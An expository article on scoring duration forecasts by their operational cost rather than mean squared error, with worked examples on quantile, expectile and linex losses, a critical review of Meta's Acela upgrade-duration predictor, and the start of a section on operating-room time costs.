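# Scoring duration predictions by their operational cost instead of mean squared error

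## How a score decides which prediction is best

Duration prediction means estimating how long a task will take, either before it starts or while it is running. Hospitals estimate how long operations will take, computing centres estimate how long queued jobs will run, transit agencies estimate journey times, and airlines estimate how much longer an engine can fly before it needs an overhaul. The estimate usually goes straight into a schedule, which reserves a room, a processor or a vehicle for the predicted time and places the next task after it.

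Few tasks take exactly the predicted time. An underprediction is shorter than the actual duration, and an overprediction is longer. When an operation's duration is underpredicted, it runs past its slot, so the next patient waits and the staff may work overtime. When the duration is overpredicted, the operation can end well before its slot does, leaving a staffed room empty. A minute of overrun need not be as harmful as a minute of idle time, but the most common measure of forecast quality, mean squared error (MSE, the average of the squared errors), penalizes errors of the same size equally in both directions.

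A task's duration is uncertain before it runs, so the information available to a scheduler amounts to a probability distribution over possible durations. A single predicted number can be only one feature of that distribution, such as its mean, its median, or the value that the task has a one-in-ten chance of exceeding. The scoring rule determines which feature is the best prediction, so changing the rule changes the best prediction even if the information about the task stays the same.

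### Training loss, evaluation score and operational cost

People often use the word "error" for three separate things. A loss function is the penalty that a learning algorithm minimises while it fits a model to past tasks. A score is the rule people use to judge or rank the finished predictions, normally on tasks the model has not seen. The operational cost is the expense, waiting, idle capacity, cancelled work or danger that a wrong prediction causes for the people or system using the schedule.

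The loss used to train a model, the metric used to report its accuracy, and the operational cost of its errors can all differ. A team can train on squared error because its software does so by default, report mean absolute error (MAE, the average size of the errors, ignoring sign) because managers understand minutes, and serve a department where an overrun costs three times as much as idleness. Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *Soft (Gaussian CDE) regression models and loss functions*, describes the usual mismatch, in which a model trained on a symmetric loss is used where underestimates cost more than overestimates. The users can then retrain the model on the new loss, which requires the old data and a method that accepts such a loss, or keep the model and adjust its output.

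Granger (2001), in *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function*, a paper first published in 1969, objected to squared error as a stand-in for cost because costs in economics and management are unlikely to be quadratic and are often asymmetric. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, found that squared error was still the most popular score overall in the 2008 volumes of leading journals in forecasting, statistics, econometrics and meteorology. In *Monthly Weather Review*, 58 of the 63 papers that scored forecasts used it. In three of the four surveys of businesses that he collected, the most popular score was the absolute percentage error, which 44 to 52 per cent of respondents used. The worked example below shows an odd consequence of using that score for durations.

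### What squared, absolute and quantile loss reward

Let $Y$ be the actual duration, $x$ the prediction and $e = Y - x$ the error, so a positive $e$ means the prediction was too low. Let $F(t)$ be the probability that the task takes at most $t$ minutes.

For squared error, the expected penalty splits into two parts:

$$E[(Y-x)^2] = \mathrm{Var}(Y) + (E[Y]-x)^2.$$

The variance does not depend on the prediction. The second part is zero when $x$ equals the mean and positive everywhere else, so the mean is the best prediction under MSE.

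Under absolute error, the best prediction is the median. Raising the prediction by a minute reduces the error by a minute for every outcome above it and increases the error by a minute for every outcome below it, so raising it lowers the expected error only while more than half of the probability lies above the prediction.

The mean and median are equal for a symmetric distribution, but durations are seldom symmetric. They cannot be negative, and a few very long tasks pull the mean above the median. A forecaster whose employer switches from MSE to MAE should therefore predict the median instead of the mean, which lowers most predictions, even though the schedule's costs have not changed.

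Quantile loss, also called pinball loss, can weight underprediction and overprediction differently. For $\tau$ between 0 and 1, the loss is $\tau$ per minute of underprediction and $1-\tau$ per minute of overprediction. The best prediction is the $\tau$-quantile, the value that the duration stays below with probability $\tau$. At $\tau = 0.5$, the two weights are equal and the best prediction is the median.

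Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, traces this kind of asymmetric linear penalty back at least to Edgeworth in 1888. Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, added regression, letting the quantile depend on known features of each case, as ordinary regression does for the mean. A scheduler can thus have a separate 0.9-quantile for each kind of task. If the fitted model contains a constant term, a share of about $\tau$ of the training cases falls below the fitted values. Anyone can run the same count on new tasks. If far fewer than nine in ten finish within their predicted 0.9-quantiles, the predictions are too low.

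### The best prediction when every minute has a price

Quantile loss becomes an operational cost once its two rates are prices. Suppose that a minute of underprediction costs $u$ and a minute of overprediction costs $o$. With $f$ for the probability density of the duration, the expected cost of predicting $x$ is

$$C(x) = u\int_x^{\infty}(y-x)f(y)\,dy + o\int_0^{x}(x-y)f(y)\,dy.$$

Now lengthen the prediction slightly. If the task would have overrun, which has probability $1-F(x)$, each extra minute saves $u$. If it would have finished in time, which has probability $F(x)$, each extra minute wastes $o$. The rate of change of the cost is therefore

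$$C'(x) = -u\,(1-F(x)) + o\,F(x).$$

Setting this to zero and collecting terms gives $(u+o)F(x) = u$, or

$$F(x^*) = \frac{u}{u+o}.$$

The second derivative, $(u+o)f(x)$, is never negative, so the solution is a minimum. The best prediction is the $u/(u+o)$ quantile, or the $r/(1+r)$ quantile in terms of the cost ratio $r = u/o$. A ratio of 1 gives the median, 3 gives the 0.75 quantile, 9 gives the 0.9 quantile and 19 gives the 0.95 quantile.

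Operations researchers call this the newsvendor result, after a seller who must buy newspapers before knowing the demand. Olivares, Terwiesch and Cassorla (2008), in *Structural Estimation of the Newsvendor Model*, state it for a hospital reserving operating-room time, where reserving too much risks an idle room and reserving too little risks an overrun. Christoffersen and Diebold (1997), in *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss*, reach the same quantile in their work on forecasting, where the cost is called "linlin" because it is linear on both sides. They point out that the distribution need not be bell-shaped. To find the best prediction, one draws the cumulative curve of the duration and reads off the minutes at which it reaches the height $u/(u+o)$.

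The formula assumes that each additional minute of error costs the same as the one before, and that the cost of one task's error does not depend on the errors of other tasks. A long chain of appointments breaks the second assumption because an early overrun delays every later appointment. The formula is hard to improve on for a single reservation with known hourly prices for overestimates and underestimates.

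### A worked example

In this example, a task's duration follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm is normally distributed. The median duration is 100 minutes, and the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.4. Each minute of underprediction costs 3, and each minute of overprediction costs 1.

The mean is $100\,e^{0.4^2/2} = 100\,e^{0.08} \approx 108.3$ minutes. The variance is the square of the mean times $(e^{0.16}-1)$, so the standard deviation is 45.1 minutes. This is also the root mean squared error (RMSE, the square root of MSE) from always predicting the mean.

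The cost-optimal prediction is the $3/(3+1) = 0.75$ quantile. The 0.75 quantile of the standard normal distribution is 0.674, so the prediction is $100\,e^{0.4\times0.674} \approx 131.0$ minutes. This is 22.6 minutes above the mean, which gives it an RMSE of $\sqrt{45.1^2+22.6^2} \approx 50.5$.

For the expected costs, one needs the average number of minutes on each side, counting the tasks that miss on the other side as zero. Write $U(x)$ for the expected minutes of underprediction. For a lognormal duration with mean $m$, with $z = \ln(x/100)/0.4$ and $\Phi$ for the standard normal cumulative probability,

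$$U(x) = m\,\Phi(0.4-z) - x\,\Phi(-z).$$

The expected minutes of overprediction are then $x - m + U(x)$. At the mean, $z = 0.2$, and expected underprediction and overprediction are both 17.2 minutes, so the expected cost is $3\times17.17 + 17.17 \approx 68.7$. At the 0.75 quantile, expected underprediction drops to 9.7 minutes and expected overprediction rises to 32.3, so the expected cost is $3\times9.71 + 32.35 \approx 61.5$.

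The predictor with the worse RMSE therefore has an operational cost about a tenth lower. The table also includes the median and a shorter prediction of 85.2 minutes, which is best under absolute percentage error.

| Prediction | Minutes | Chance of an overrun | RMSE | MAE | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for percentage error | 85.2 | 66% | 50.7 | 35.9 | 95.0 |
| Median | 100.0 | 50% | 45.9 | 33.7 | 75.7 |
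| Mean | 108.3 | 42% | 45.1 | 34.3 | 68.7 |
| 0.75 quantile | 131.0 | 25% | 50.5 | 42.1 | 61.5 |

The first and last rows have nearly the same RMSE, but one costs one and a half times as much as the other. Squared error depends on how far a prediction is from the mean, not on whether it is above or below it, so an analyst who saw only the RMSE column could not tell the cheapest of the four predictions from the most expensive.

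The saving from predicting the correct quantile instead of the mean depends on the cost ratio and on whether the costs shift the best prediction in the same direction as the skew shifts the mean. The mean of this distribution is its 0.58 quantile, so it is the best prediction when the cost ratio is 1.38. At a ratio of 2, the correct quantile saves less than 3 per cent. At a ratio of 10, it saves 47 per cent, reducing the expected cost from 189 to about 100. If overprediction instead costs twice as much as underprediction, the saving is 18 per cent, because the long tail keeps the mean well above the best prediction.

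A real forecasting problem showed gains of similar size. Dress, Lessmann and von Mettenheim (2017), in *Residual Value Forecasting Using Asymmetric Cost Functions*, predicted the resale prices of leased cars, where forecasting too high is the more expensive mistake. When they weighted that mistake twice as heavily as the opposite one, their best cost-aware method reduced decision costs by about 8 per cent compared with the best conventional model, and stronger asymmetry gave larger gains. They assumed the 2:1 ratio and measured the gain with the same kind of cost formula, so the figure is not a saving that a leasing company actually made. They call such formulas approximations that do not compute a monetary cost.

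### Other shapes of cost

Linear costs suit overtime paid at an hourly rate or a machine rented by the minute. They penalize long delays too little when the second hour of delay does more harm than the first.

One alternative keeps the square and makes it lopsided: $u\,e^2$ for an underprediction and $o\,e^2$ for an overprediction. Its best prediction is an expectile, a measure that goes back to the asymmetric least squares of Powell and Newey (1987), in *Asymmetric Least Squares Estimation and Testing*. With $\tau = u/(u+o)$, the $\tau$-expectile is the value $x$ at which

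$$\tau\,E[\max(Y-x,0)] = (1-\tau)\,E[\max(x-Y,0)].$$

At $\tau = 0.5$ the two expected amounts are equal and $x$ is the mean. Unlike a quantile, which depends only on how many tasks overrun, an expectile also depends on how long they overrun. Doubling the worst overruns would raise the 0.75 expectile but leave the 0.75 quantile unchanged. In the example, weights of 3 and 1 on the squared errors give an expectile of 128.8 minutes, which is close to the quantile by coincidence.

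A queue can produce a quadratic cost. Suppose people arrive at a steady rate at a counter that is blocked until the current task ends. If the task overruns by $t$ minutes, the number of people waiting and their average wait both grow in proportion to $t$, so the total waiting time grows with $t^2$. It is harder to think of a reason why the cost of idle time would grow with the square of its length, so a realistic cost function for this counter might well be quadratic for overruns and linear for idle time.

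Linear-exponential loss, or linex, goes further:

$$L(e) = b\,[\exp(ae) - ae - 1],\qquad b>0.$$

When $a$ is positive, the linex penalty grows roughly linearly with overprediction and exponentially with underprediction. It can represent a cost that escalates, such as a delay that first makes one crew late, then causes missed connections, then leaves a fleet in the wrong cities, or a part that stays in service past the point of failure. The ratio between the two penalties grows with the size of the error. For $a = 0.05$ per minute, the penalty for underprediction is 2.7 times the penalty for overprediction when the error is 30 minutes, 7.8 times at 60 minutes, and 79 times at 120 minutes. Anyone who adopts linex should check whether large errors really cost that much, because those errors will dominate the fit. The same caution applies to a related score, exponential on both sides, that is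 used for predictions of the remaining life of aircraft engines.

Christoffersen and Diebold found that the best prediction under linex cost, for a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, is $\mu + a\sigma^2/2$. Under linear costs, the best prediction for the same distribution is $\mu + \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(u/(u+o))$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If the standard deviation of a task's duration doubles, the margin added to the mean doubles under linear costs and quadruples under linex.

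The assumption of normality matters for linex in a way it does not for linear costs. The best prediction under linex is generally $x = \frac{1}{a}\ln E[\exp(aY)]$, and for a lognormal duration with positive $a$ that expectation is infinite. Under the lognormal model, every prediction for the example task therefore has infinite expected linex loss. Real durations have some upper limit, which makes the expected loss finite, but the best prediction then depends heavily on where one sets that limit.

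Two common scores also reward predictions that few schedulers would want. The absolute percentage error divides the error by the actual duration, so a given miss counts most on tasks that turn out short. Gneiting shows that the best prediction under this score is the median of the distribution whose density is proportional to $f(y)/y$. For the example task, that median is 85.2 minutes, as the table shows, and a predictor tuned to this score underpredicts two tasks in three. No plausible schedule has a cost of this form. The second score divides by the prediction instead of the actual duration, which raises the best prediction to 117.4 minutes, above the median duration.

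The hit rate is the share of predictions that land within a fixed tolerance of the outcome. The prediction that scores best is the midpoint of the interval, twice as wide as the tolerance, that is most likely to contain the outcome. With a tolerance of 10 minutes, the best prediction for the example task is 85.8 minutes. The hit rate could reflect the true operational cost where missing by an hour is no worse than missing by 11 minutes, as with a delivery window that is either met or missed.

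| Score | Penalty | Feature it rewards | Best prediction in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | $e^2$ | Mean | 108.3 |
| Absolute error | $\lvert e\rvert$ | Median | 100.0 |
| Quantile loss, 3:1 | $3e$ if $e>0$, otherwise $\lvert e\rvert$ | 0.75 quantile | 131.0 |
| Asymmetric squared error, 3:1 | $3e^2$ if $e>0$, otherwise $e^2$ | 0.75 expectile | 128.8 |
| Linex, $a>0$ | $b[\exp(ae)-ae-1]$ | $\frac{1}{a}\ln E[\exp(aY)]$ | None (infinite) |
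| Absolute percentage error | $\lvert e\rvert/Y$ | Median after reweighting by $1/y$ | 85.2 |
| Error relative to the prediction | $\lvert e\rvert/x$ | Median after reweighting by $y$ | 117.4 |
| Miss by more than 10 minutes | 1 if $\lvert e\rvert>10$, otherwise 0 | Midpoint of the likeliest 20-minute interval | 85.8 |

### Adding a margin to an existing prediction

Hospitals and computing centres often have a working predictor of the mean that they would rather not rebuild. In 1969, Granger suggested adding a constant to every prediction, which he called useful although suboptimal. Yamaguchi, Yamaguchi and Nishii (2019), in *Minimizing the Expected Value of the Asymmetric Loss*, derived the constant for linear costs when the errors follow a normal or closely related distribution. The calculation needs only the distribution of past errors and the unit costs of over- and under-prediction,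 so it works even for a model that nobody can inspect. They also proved that the correction reduces both the average cost and its variability.

Adding the same margin to every mean prediction can be worse than adding none on the most predictable tasks, because the right margin depends on the uncertainty of the individual case, as Christoffersen and Diebold showed. Suppose that durations are normally distributed and that each minute of underestimation costs three times as much as a minute of overestimation. The correct margin is 27 minutes for tasks with a standard deviation of 40 minutes, but under 7 for a routine task with a standard deviation of 10. Adding 27 minutes to the routine task's mean gives an expected cost of about 27, compared with 16 for the uncorrected mean and 12.7 for the correct quantile.

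That is a reason to build the costs in earlier, or at least to estimate a spread for each task along with its mean. Dress and colleagues found on their car data that accounting for asymmetric costs while fitting the model worked better than correcting its predictions afterwards. Hernández-Orallo instead keeps the ordinary model, estimates a variance for each prediction, treats the outcome as normally distributed and computes the prediction with the lowest expected cost under whatever costs apply that day. The normal approximation is doubtful for strongly skewed durations, but the model doesn't need retraining when the costs change. Granger (1999), in *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions*, concluded more broadly that forecasts based on the mean are optimal only in a very limited class of situations, and that forecasters should in general supply the whole distribution.

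### Consistent scores

So far we have started with the costs and derived the prediction from them. But the organiser of a forecasting competition, or a hospital comparing two vendors, already has the predictions and must choose a fair score.

Gneiting used a small simulation to show how a score can favor a worse forecaster. Three forecasters predicted a volatile asset value, which was strongly skewed, as durations are. The statistician knew the true process and always gave the correct mean. The optimist predicted 5 every day and the pessimist 0.05, regardless of what had happened. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician had the lowest squared error, at 5.07, compared with 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. But the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error than the statistician, 0.96 compared with 0.97, and by far the lowest percentage error. The optimist had the lowest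 error relative to the forecast.

The statistician's only mistake was to report the mean even when the score was not squared error. Gneiting added a fourth forecaster who had the same knowledge but learned the score in advance and reported the best number for it. That forecaster tied with the statistician on squared error and won on every other score. Under absolute error, the best prediction was the median, which for this process is less than half the mean.

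The remedy is to match score and request. A score $S$ is consistent for a feature $T$ of the distribution if reporting that feature gives the lowest expected score, whatever the distribution $F$ may be:

$$E_F[S(T(F),Y)] \le E_F[S(x,Y)]\quad\text{for every } x.$$

A score is consistent for a feature of the forecast distribution, such as its mean, if reporting that feature minimizes the expected score. It is strictly consistent if only that feature reaches the minimum. Squared error is consistent for the mean, absolute error for the median and quantile loss for the corresponding quantile. Gneiting credits the term to Murphy and Daan, who wrote in 1985 about weather forecasters working under a directive such as "forecast the expected value". Forecasters must be told beforehand either the score or the feature wanted. A request for a "best estimate" specifies neither, so different forecasters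 may report different features. *Coherence and elicitability* (2013) warns more generally that a score that is not consistent for the requested feature can lead to badly mistaken conclusions about who forecasts well.

Many scores besides squared error are consistent for the mean, and many besides quantile loss are consistent for a given quantile, such as quantile loss computed on the logarithms of prediction and outcome. *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) gives the corresponding family of scores for a compromise between quantiles and expectiles. Any change of scale that preserves order, such as taking logarithms, also preserves quantiles, but it may not preserve the mean. An analyst who trains on squared error in log-minutes and then converts back to minutes gets 100 minutes for the example task, which is the median, while believing that the method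 targets the mean.

Weighting a score can also change the best prediction by accident. Gneiting proved that multiplying a score by a weight that depends on the outcome has the same effect on the best prediction as keeping the score and reweighting the distribution. Suppose a computing centre multiplies squared errors by the actual running time because it reasonably considers long jobs more important. The best prediction then changes from the mean to $E[Y^2]/E[Y]$, which is 127.1 minutes in the example. The weight favours longer predictions even though the centre never decided how harmful underprediction is.

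Some features have no consistent score. One is the average duration of the worst tenth of cases, known in finance as conditional value-at-risk. A manager might want that figure for planning, but no consistent score can rank forecasters who supply only that figure.

### When mean squared error is the right score

MSE is the right choice when the operational cost is quadratic in the error and equal for overestimates and underestimates. In the blocked counter example, the cost of underestimating is quadratic. The cost of idle time, which comes from overestimating, is rarely quadratic, so anyone who assumes it is should explain why.

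Mean squared error also does no harm when durations and costs are both symmetric. Granger proved that under fairly general conditions a symmetric cost function calls for no correction to the mean. If a task is as likely to exceed its mean duration by a given amount as to fall short by that amount, and errors cost the same in both directions, the mean and median are equal, so it hardly matters which one a score selects. Short, standardised tasks may come close to this.

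The strongest reason to use MSE is that somebody needs the mean itself. The means of individual tasks add up to the mean of their total, which is generally not true of other features. For a department with ten independent tasks like the one in the example, the expected total workload is ten times the mean, or 1,083 minutes. Ten medians add up to 1,000 minutes, which is 83 minutes too few. Ten 0.75 quantiles add up to 1,310 minutes, but the 0.75 quantile of the total is only about 1,180 because long and short tasks partly cancel out. A planner who hires staff by the month based on the sum of predicted durations should ask for means and score them with MSE, even if the colleague who books individual rooms needs the 0.75 quantile of the same tasks.

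## Software upgrades in Meta's data centres

Meta's service-level target is for at least 95 per cent of the software upgrades scheduled on its servers to finish in their allotted time; it does not put a price on each minute of overrun. *Cost-Aware Duration Prediction for Software Upgrades in Datacenters* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Acela, a system that predicts how long each upgrade will take and builds that target into the score used to select the prediction model.

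A server cannot do its normal work during an upgrade, so Meta takes a group of servers out of service, moves their work to spare "buffer" servers, runs the upgrades in a fixed window, and then goes on to the next group. Meta (2024) calls this rotation a maintenance train and guarantees that all capacity except the part under maintenance stays available. Longer windows would slow the rotation or tie up more spare servers. According to Leonhardi, Kalyvianaki and colleagues (2026), in *PIMS*, Meta aims to install a new operating system across its fleet within 45 days and new firmware within 90, with as small a buffer as possible.

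Each server needs particular upgrades, so the scheduler cannot move a long one to a less busy machine. It can only decide how many of the server's pending upgrades to attempt in this window. If it attempts too many and the server is still busy when the window closes, Meta marks the server for repair and moves its work to another reserve. Staff may then have to inspect the machine by hand, because a slow server is hard to tell from a faulty one. If the scheduler attempts too few, the server is idle for the rest of the window and the remaining upgrades wait for the next cycle. Meta's older scheduler assumed the same worst-case duration for every upgrade, and upgrades filled only 20 to 40 per cent of the window on average.

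*Acela* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper on the system, gives a small example of the asymmetry. Three upgrades take 10, 20 and 21 seconds, and the window is 50 seconds. If every prediction is one second too short, the predictions add up to 48 seconds, so the scheduler attempts all three upgrades. They take 51 seconds, and the server goes offline. If every prediction is one second too long, the predictions add up to 54 seconds, so the scheduler completes two upgrades and postpones the third. The total error is three seconds in both cases.

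A penalty per minute of error fits this problem badly, because the harm an error does depends on whether it changes the number of upgrades the scheduler tries to fit in. If the window in the example had been 52 seconds, the underpredictions would have done no harm and the overpredictions would have postponed an upgrade unnecessarily.

In the 2026 paper, Ding and colleagues distinguish four kinds of misprediction:

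- Underprediction can overfill the window and delay the server's return.
- Extreme underprediction often happens when failing hardware makes an upgrade drag on. The server needs repair anyway, but its very long duration (a "straggler") can enter the training data and inflate later predictions.
- Overprediction wastes some of the window, but in small amounts it helps upgrades finish on time.
- Extreme overprediction brings back the idle windows of the worst-case scheduler.

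They therefore want predictions that are usually a little too long and rarely much too long.

### How Acela selects a model

Acela predicts the duration of firmware upgrades, which replace the low-level software in components such as disks and network cards. These upgrades typically take one to two hours and vary more than operating-system upgrades. Each of the eight firmware types has its own model. The inputs are 24 features, including the server model, the current and target firmware versions, and the kind of restart required.

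The models are gradient-boosted trees, which sum the outputs of decision trees trained in sequence, each on the errors left by the earlier ones. Acela trains them with quantile loss, so they estimate a high quantile of the duration instead of its mean.

Before training, Acela makes truncated copies of the data, one without the longest 1 per cent of upgrades and one without the longest 0.1 per cent. For the firmware of a power-management chip, the 0.95-quantile model had a mean absolute error of 1,876 when trained on all the data and 334 when trained without the longest 1 per cent. These errors are apparently in seconds, the unit in which the paper plots durations. Both versions of the model overpredicted 99 per cent of upgrades.

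Removing stragglers lowers a quantile because it leaves fewer long tasks. In a single distribution, the 0.95 quantile of the shortest 99 per cent is the $0.95\times0.99 = 0.9405$ quantile of the whole. Where long durations are sparse, this small change can shorten the prediction by many minutes. It also puts the model slightly below the 95 per cent target, so Acela also needs candidates at higher quantiles.

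Acela trains models at several quantiles on each version of the data and compares them on more recent upgrades. Let $A$ be a model's MAE on those upgrades and $R$ its overprediction rate, the share of upgrades for which the prediction exceeds the actual duration. The selection score is

$$
\text{score} =
\begin{cases}
A & \text{if } R \ge 0.95,\\
\bigl(\alpha(1-R)+1\bigr)A & \text{if } R < 0.95,
\end{cases}
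$$

and the model with the lowest score wins. Ding and colleagues report a penalty weight of $\alpha = 10$, which they chose by cross-validation from 0.1, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000.

MAE mainly serves here to choose among models that already overpredict often enough, where it counts against those that overpredict by too much.

However, the overprediction rate $R$ is only a proxy for Meta's target, because it counts upgrades that finish within their own predicted time rather than within the window. An upgrade can take longer than predicted and still finish in the window if another ends early or the schedule has slack.

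### Lower error and more cancellations

Ding and colleagues compared quantile loss with squared error, absolute error, and Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. Models trained with these three symmetric losses overpredicted the duration of only about half of the upgrades. The model trained with quantile loss reached the 95 per cent overprediction rate, but its MAE was 1.2 to 2.4 times theirs.

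The roughly 50 per cent rate is expected for absolute error, which targets the median. Nobody added a margin to the symmetric predictions, so the comparison does not show that only quantile loss could have reached 95 per cent. An appendix by Ding and colleagues includes a simple asymmetric alternative, which predicts the 95th percentile of past durations. It overpredicted more often than the symmetric models, but its MAE was large, so much of Acela's advantage over that rule comes from using the features of each server and upgrade.

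The effect on the schedule is a better test of the predictions. Ding and colleagues simulated one group of servers with 14,515 requested upgrades, using predicted durations from four sources. The squared-error model used the same kind of boosted trees as Acela.

| Prediction | Scheduled | Completed | Cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed worst case | 9,241 | 9,234 | 7 |
| Average for the upgrade type | 11,604 | 11,495 | 109 |
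| Squared-error model | 12,041 | 11,941 | 100 |
| Acela | 11,972 | 11,963 | 9 |

Acela scheduled 69 fewer upgrades than the squared-error model but completed 22 more. Because it had more completions and fewer cancellations, it ranks higher in this simulation regardless of how heavily cancellations are penalised.

Acela completed only 22 more upgrades than the squared-error model, however. Compared with the worst-case scheduler, the squared-error model completed 2,707 more upgrades and Acela 2,729 more, so about 99 per cent of the improvement came from predicting durations at all. Acela's main benefit over the squared-error model was 91 fewer cancellations, which matters if each one sends a server to repair.

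Every method in the table also met the service-level target easily. Under the squared-error model, only 0.83 per cent of upgrades were cancelled, even though such models underpredict about half the time. At least in this group, 95 per cent of upgrades could be completed with an overprediction rate far below 95 per cent.

The choice of quantile made little difference to throughput either. When Ding and colleagues varied it from 0.5 to 0.99 on the same group, completed upgrades stayed between roughly 11,950 and 11,965. Cancellations were lowest at 0.95 and 0.99. MAE first fell as the quantile rose above 0.5. Ding and colleagues attribute this to a skewed distribution with its median above its mean, but skew cannot be the reason, because a model at the 0.5 quantile already targets the median. Upgrades that ran longer in the test period than in the training period would produce the same pattern.

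The 2022 paper has stronger evidence for the loss itself, also from simulation. Ding and colleagues used records from seven data centres and tested on the last seven days. Boosted trees with squared error took 4.28 times as many servers offline as boosted trees with quantile loss, and caused 2.8 times as much downtime. In a separate example on one group of servers, the squared-error model took 4 per cent of servers offline and the quantile model took 2 per cent, although the squared-error model had less than half the percentage error.

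### What happened in production

Meta also evaluated Acela using nearly a million real upgrades, made in one month across 198 groups of servers. Acela supplied the durations for 151 groups, while the other 47 kept the fixed worst-case durations.

Ding and colleagues report that the average Acela group scheduled 33 per cent more upgrades than the other groups (5,182 compared with 3,888) and completed 41 per cent more (4,989 compared with 3,536). Upgrades filled 47.1 per cent of the window with Acela and 37.8 per cent without it. The average cancellation rate was 2.8 per cent with Acela, within the 5 per cent limit, and 6.6 per cent without it, about 2.4 times as high.

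Dividing the average counts gives higher cancellation rates of 3.7 and 9.1 per cent, so the groups with more upgrades must have cancelled a larger share of them. Acela meets the target by either calculation.

These results are good evidence that Meta's new arrangement works better than its old one, but they provide little evidence about quantile loss. They compare learned predictions with a single fixed duration, and the simulation suggests that a squared-error model would have produced nearly all of the extra throughput. The scheduler also changed. When two upgrades have equal priority, it now picks the one with the shorter predicted duration, which raises the number completed whatever loss the model was trained with. Ding and colleagues attribute the improvement to the combination of prediction and scheduling.

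They also do not report assigning groups to the two methods at random. They say they used Acela in more groups because it increases the number of scheduled upgrades. If the 47 remaining groups had older hardware or longer upgrades, that would explain some of the difference.

Scheduling with worst-case durations should make cancellations rare. The cancellation rate was 0.08 per cent in the simulation, but the same approach had a rate of 6.6 per cent in production. Ding and colleagues explain that the old scheduler ignored actual durations and could place a long upgrade in too short a window. If so, its "worst case" was too short for the slowest upgrades, and the simulated group included few of them.

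The researchers did not deploy the squared-error model, because each server undergoes a specific upgrade only once and a trial would have taken considerable engineering work. The engineering work is an understandable reason, but the one-time upgrades do not rule out a comparison between groups, which is how they evaluated Acela.

### How much rests on the penalty weight

The paper prints the MAE, overprediction rate and score of six candidate models for each firmware type, so a reader can check the selection. The printed scores do not follow from the stated weight of 10. For the board management controller, one candidate has an MAE of 125, an overprediction rate of 94 per cent and a printed score of 75,159. With $\alpha = 10$, the formula gives $(10\times0.06+1)\times125 = 200$. Solving for the weight instead gives

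$$\alpha = \frac{75{,}159/125-1}{0.06} \approx 10{,}000.$$

The other penalized scores also imply a weight of about 10,000, allowing for rounding. The most likely explanation is that the calculation used $\alpha = 100$ and expressed the overprediction rate in percentage points, which is equivalent to a weight of 10,000. The cross-validation included 100 but not 10,000.

The difference changes which models win. The table below compares the selected model for three firmware types with a candidate that misses the target.

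| Firmware | Overprediction rate | MAE | Printed score | Score with $\alpha=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board controller, selected | 99% | 179 | 179 | 179 |
| Board controller, alternative | 94% | 125 | 75,159 | 200 |
| Disk, selected | 100% | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| Disk, alternative | 94% | 25 | 14,835 | 40 |
| Network card, selected | 100% | 196 | 196 | 196 |
| Network card, alternative | 94% | 82 | 49,051 | 131 |

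With a weight of 10, Acela would select models that miss the target for disks and network cards. An engineer who implemented the published formula and weight would therefore build a different system from the one in the paper's score table.

The selected models score best once the weight exceeds about 7 for the board controller, 14 for disks and 23 for network cards. Of the five values that Ding and colleagues tried, 0.1 and 1 would select models that miss the target for all three types, 10 would do so for two, and 100 and 1,000 would select models that meet it for all three. Any weight above about 23 gives the same selections, so at 10,000 the penalty works as a hard constraint that rules out every model below 95 per cent and leaves the one with the lowest MAE to be chosen from the rest. The 2022 paper used the same rule, which needs no weight.

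The hard constraint is not obviously the better choice for Meta. For network cards, the alternative falls one percentage point short of the required overprediction rate but has less than half the MAE. Whether Meta should reject it depends on how much harm a cancelled upgrade does compared with idle time in the window, and the score measures neither. The score also accounts for the size of each underprediction only through MAE, which treats underpredictions and overpredictions the same.

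A hard constraint has another weakness, which was found earlier in wind power forecasting. Some forecasters there scored prediction intervals by the coverage width-based criterion, which is the intervals' average width, multiplied by a penalty if they contain too few of the outcomes. Pinson and Tastu (2014), in *Discussion of "Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts"*, showed that a useless forecast can beat a perfect one under this criterion. In their example, outcomes lie between 0 and 1, mostly near the ends, and the intervals must contain 90 per cent of them. The correct interval runs from 0.017 to 0.983 and scores 0.966. A forecaster who gives the whole range nine times in ten and a single point the tenth time also achieves 90 per cent coverage, but gets a better score of 0.9.

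Acela's score has the same defect because it checks the overprediction rate only on average. Suppose that upgrade durations are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 10 minutes for half of the upgrades and 40 minutes for the other half. Predicting the 0.95 quantile for every upgrade gives an MAE of 42.2 minutes. Predicting the 0.98 quantile for the less variable upgrades and the 0.92 quantile for the more variable ones still overpredicts 95 per cent of durations, but reduces the MAE to 39.9 minutes. The score is therefore not consistent for the 0.95 quantile, because it rewards predictions that let the more variable upgrades overrun more often, even though their overruns are the longest.

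This defect matters more the harder a forecaster optimises the score. *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues, 2025) rated the coverage width-based criterion among the two most dependable of the measures it compared. Its benchmark tested how the measures ranked given sets of predictions, while Pinson and Tastu considered a forecaster who tailors predictions to the score. Acela is closer to the benchmark, since it trains its models on quantile loss and uses the score only to choose among a few of them. Ranking those candidates by their 0.95 quantile loss on the recent upgrades would avoid both the defect and the need for a penalty weight, but it would penalise a minute of underprediction 19 times as much as a minute of overprediction.

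## Surgery times and the operating-room day

A staffed operating room, like one of Meta's maintenance windows, has a fixed number of hours for several tasks of uncertain length. Underprediction causes waiting and overtime. It can also prolong a patient's fasting and, if the day runs late enough, lead the hospital to cancel the last case. Overprediction leaves a staffed room idle and can postpone an operation that would have fitted into the day.

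### What a minute costs

*Understanding Costs of Care in the Operating Room* (Childers and Maggard-Gibbons, 2018) estimates the average cost of operating-room time at $36 to $37 per minute, based on the financial reports of 302 California hospitals for the 2014 fiscal year. The estimate includes wages, routine supplies, cleaning, instrument repair, the recovery room and a share of general expenses such as security. It excludes implants and anaesthesia, which hospitals account for separately. Earlier estimates ranged from $7 to more than $100 per minute, probably because they included different expenses.

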